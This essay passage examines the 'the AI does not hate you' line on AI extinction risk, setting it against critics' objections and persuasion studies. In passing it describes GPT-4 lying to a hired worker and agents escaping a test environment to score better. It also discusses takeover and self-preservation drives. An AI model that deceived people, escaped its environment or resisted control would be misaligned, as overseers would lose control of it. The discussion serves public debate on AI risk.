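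|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | It has a use for your matter | Not mentioned, apart from "can" | It takes you apart |
| Ants | It wants the ground | With machines that ants can't stop | It builds where they live |
| Gorillas | Not mentioned | By thinking and cooperating better | Not mentioned, and they may survive |

The ant comparison explains motive best. Most people have benefited from a building site and know that the builders had nothing against the ants. The comparison involves no exotic technology, and it also suits people who think the atoms line gives the wrong mechanism. But builders have never come close to wiping out ants, so it fits a local disaster better than extinction.

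The line can also support a different conclusion. Goertzel, a researcher trying to build general AI, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence* (2015). He points out that ants couldn't predict whether people moving onto a new continent would destroy the colonies there. He thinks we are no better at predicting what a far more advanced AI would do, and that it might go somewhere else and leave us alone.

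The gorilla comparison explains power best. People didn't come to dominate gorillas by being stronger, so pointing out that an AI has no muscles doesn't refute it. But the comparison doesn't show what the AI would want, since people have shot gorillas, cleared their forests and also guarded them in reserves. It also gives a sceptic something definite to dispute. Grace and Young note that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them, and that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out.

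Grace and Young illustrate the argument with an orangutan, and ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Unlike the atoms line and the comparisons with ants and gorillas, this question reflects the fact that people are building the AI, so they have some influence over its goals and could decide not to build it.

Unlike the animal comparisons, the atoms line uses the word "you". It is about the listener's own body, which probably helps people remember it. It is also the most specific of the three about how people would die, which makes it the easiest to dismiss as far-fetched.

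### Too much like a film

In September 2026 the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told the podcaster Yascha Mounk that extinction through AI is "a made-up risk". He wouldn't rule it out, but he likened it to aliens landing tomorrow and thought people worried about it mainly because of science fiction and films. Kaplan does think AI is powerful. He has argued that general AI may already exist, and he expects AI products to do real damage if companies don't test them properly.

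Kaplan was talking about the whole idea of extinction, but his charge fits the second half of the atoms line particularly well. Yudkowsky rejects the angry robot but then describes a machine that uses people as raw material, much as the machines in *The Matrix* farm people for power. A listener could easily miss the point about motive and think Yudkowsky has only swapped one film plot for another.

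The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction to the subject, answers the charge that this is science fiction by pointing to serious people who share the worry. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind for $400 million, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board. This shows that some people with money and expertise took the risk seriously, but they could have been wrong. A better answer is that whether something has appeared in a story doesn't tell you whether it will happen. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and they were later built, but he also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which hasn't happened.

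Kaplan compares AI to a toy that a child chokes on, to the surprise of the company that made it. His example is closer to the atoms line than he might like, because the toy also harms without hatred. Unlike the toy, though, the AI in the line would keep looking for ways to get what it was after if someone tried to stop it. Kaplan promised to object whenever Mounk used language that attributed intentions to AI systems, so he would presumably object to "use" as well as to "hate".

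Frightening stories about real systems can also backfire when somebody checks them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied about why it needed help. The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and a false name, though it came up with the lie itself. Nobody can expose the atoms line in this way, because it isn't about anything that has happened, but for the same reason it gives a doubter no evidence.

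Mounk mentioned a stranger possibility, that AIs might learn how to behave from stories about AIs taking over the world. If so, repeating the atoms line could do harm even if it persuaded every human who read it. He didn't pursue the idea or give evidence for it.

### "Computers don't want"

Quanta's essay suggests that people fear desire in a machine but don't much fear intelligence. The AI in the atoms line doesn't hate you, but it must still want something, or it would have no use for your atoms. Some critics think the case for alarm goes wrong by assuming that desire.

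Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's response to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a computer only follows instructions, though the results can be too complicated for anyone to predict. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. But the post argues that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. It attributes an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to training, and says that treating the AI as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

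An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, claims that AI alarmists have retreated from predicting that AI would develop malign intentions to insisting that intentions don't matter. It complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, then dismiss the question as one "between you and your dictionary". The essay argues that much of their argument makes sense only if machines wake up, and that we need to know whether an AI really wants things to predict what it will do.

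The atoms line is evidence against the charge of retreat, at least in Yudkowsky's case. The essay dates the change to the past two years or so, but in 2006 he had already denied that the AI would hate anyone. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that by "wants" they mean only that an AI "will behave as though it wants things". It will steer towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt when circumstances change. They treat whether it has feelings as a separate question and leave it open.

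That definition is enough for Stockfish, because you don't need to decide whether Stockfish is conscious to predict that it will take an undefended queen. It is also enough for the atoms line, because an AI that behaved exactly as though it wanted your atoms would take them. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post made the related point that following simple instructions at one level can amount to acting as an agent at a higher one, which may also be how brains work.

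The definition doesn't settle whether future AIs will behave this way, and experts disagree. In Field's survey, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced ones.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that humans don't work like that. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't try to acquire all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them. She also thinks that AI's use of language misleads us. Nobody worries that Sora, an AI that makes videos, will resist being switched off before it finishes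 one, because Sora doesn't talk.

Mitchell is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent single-minded. But people fetching coffee care about other things too, and companies are trying to build systems that persist with a task. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that these companies want "AI employees" who can act independently, and that an AI often has to make a plan and get round errors just to answer a question. Kaplan blames OpenAI's test environment, which he thinks the company designed badly and ran poorly, for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That explains how the agents got out, but not why they looked for ways to score better once they were out, which is the kind of behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting.

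The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo sets a higher standard for caring. He told Quanta that for an AI to care about its survival, it would need something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and could fail at any time. Such a machine "would not be indifferent to anything it does", and might put off your request because it was overheating. By this standard, today's AIs care about nothing, including themselves. The atoms line doesn't need an AI that cares in Di Paolo's sense, but its wording may suggest one. People don't normally say that a lawnmower doesn't hate grass, because nobody thinks it could. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop imagining the AI as a person, but telling them that it neither hates nor loves them invites them to imagine something that could do either, perhaps a very cold person.

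### From possible to likely

Goertzel's main complaint is about probability. He reduces the case made by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues to three steps:

1. Many possible minds are far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them.
2. The powerful AIs that humans build, or those AIs' descendants, will be indifferent to humans.
3. Powerful AIs that are indifferent to humans will probably do them harm.

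Goertzel finds the first step hard to dispute and the third hard to assess. He thinks the arguments show that the second step, which is the core, is *possible*, while people at Yudkowsky's institute talked as if it were highly probable or nearly certain. Thermodynamics also allows your head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken, he writes, and we don't spend much time worrying about that. People at the institute liked to say that a mind picked at random wouldn't care about us, but people will design and teach the AIs they build, so those minds won't be random.

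The atoms line is open to this charge because Yudkowsky used "can" to hedge about whether the AI would take your atoms, but did not hedge about whether it would be indifferent to you. When the line is quoted without the chapter's stipulation that the AI is unFriendly, it presents that indifference as a fact.

One argument for the second step doesn't rely on random minds. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* claims that an AI can learn to pursue a target without wanting that target in particular. Evolution selected our ancestors for having many descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and humans later invented birth control. If training an AI works in a similar way, its makers could shape its mind at every stage and still end up with an AI whose goals they didn't choose. This answers Goertzel's point about randomness,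 but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The post says that it offers very little argument for the claim, and programmers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and correct them.

Goertzel doesn't give odds either, saying only that the chance of advanced AI killing everyone is "not that high". He also accepts much of the background, including that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people, perhaps within years of reaching our level. With everyone's lives at stake, even a modest probability would justify a lot of caution. Anyone making that argument should say that the probability may be modest, a point that is missing from the atoms line.

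### What the experiments tested

The line is memorable, since people have repeated it for years. Many of them already agreed, though, so the repetition doesn't show that it changes minds. A few researchers have tested whether arguments about AI risk persuade people, but none tested this line.

The largest test is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

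In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from around 24 per cent. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. Participants also rated the argument about music the third most compelling, which makes it hard to know what the ratings measured.

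Arguments about human affairs getting out of hand, such as the argument that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AIs as powerful new agents came next. One was the second species argument, which is close to the gorilla image. Another was about highly competent AIs with goals that are bad for people, and it shares most of its premises with the atoms line. But if the organisers divided participants evenly, only about 45 people read each argument and about 16 of those changed their estimate, which is too few to trust the order.

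The argument from expert opinion, the kind of answer the *Superintelligence FAQ* gives, did worst. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned that experts put the risk at around 5 per cent, which was lower than many participants' own estimates and may have pulled them down. In an early round that also listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. A slogan has an advantage here because it presents no counterarguments, though people who reply to it may raise some.

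Field's survey included an experiment in which each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random: an explanation by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a small difference.

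In the same survey, 63 per cent of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so most of these experts would have to work out for themselves why an AI would want people's atoms. Participants who knew more about the idea were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more about the subject.

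The biggest shift came after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered a survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered theirs. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered theirs.

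These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they already put the risk at about 50%. The survey had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Even if Soares quoted the atoms line that evening, the survey couldn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the talk. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same argument, including the line for only one of them.
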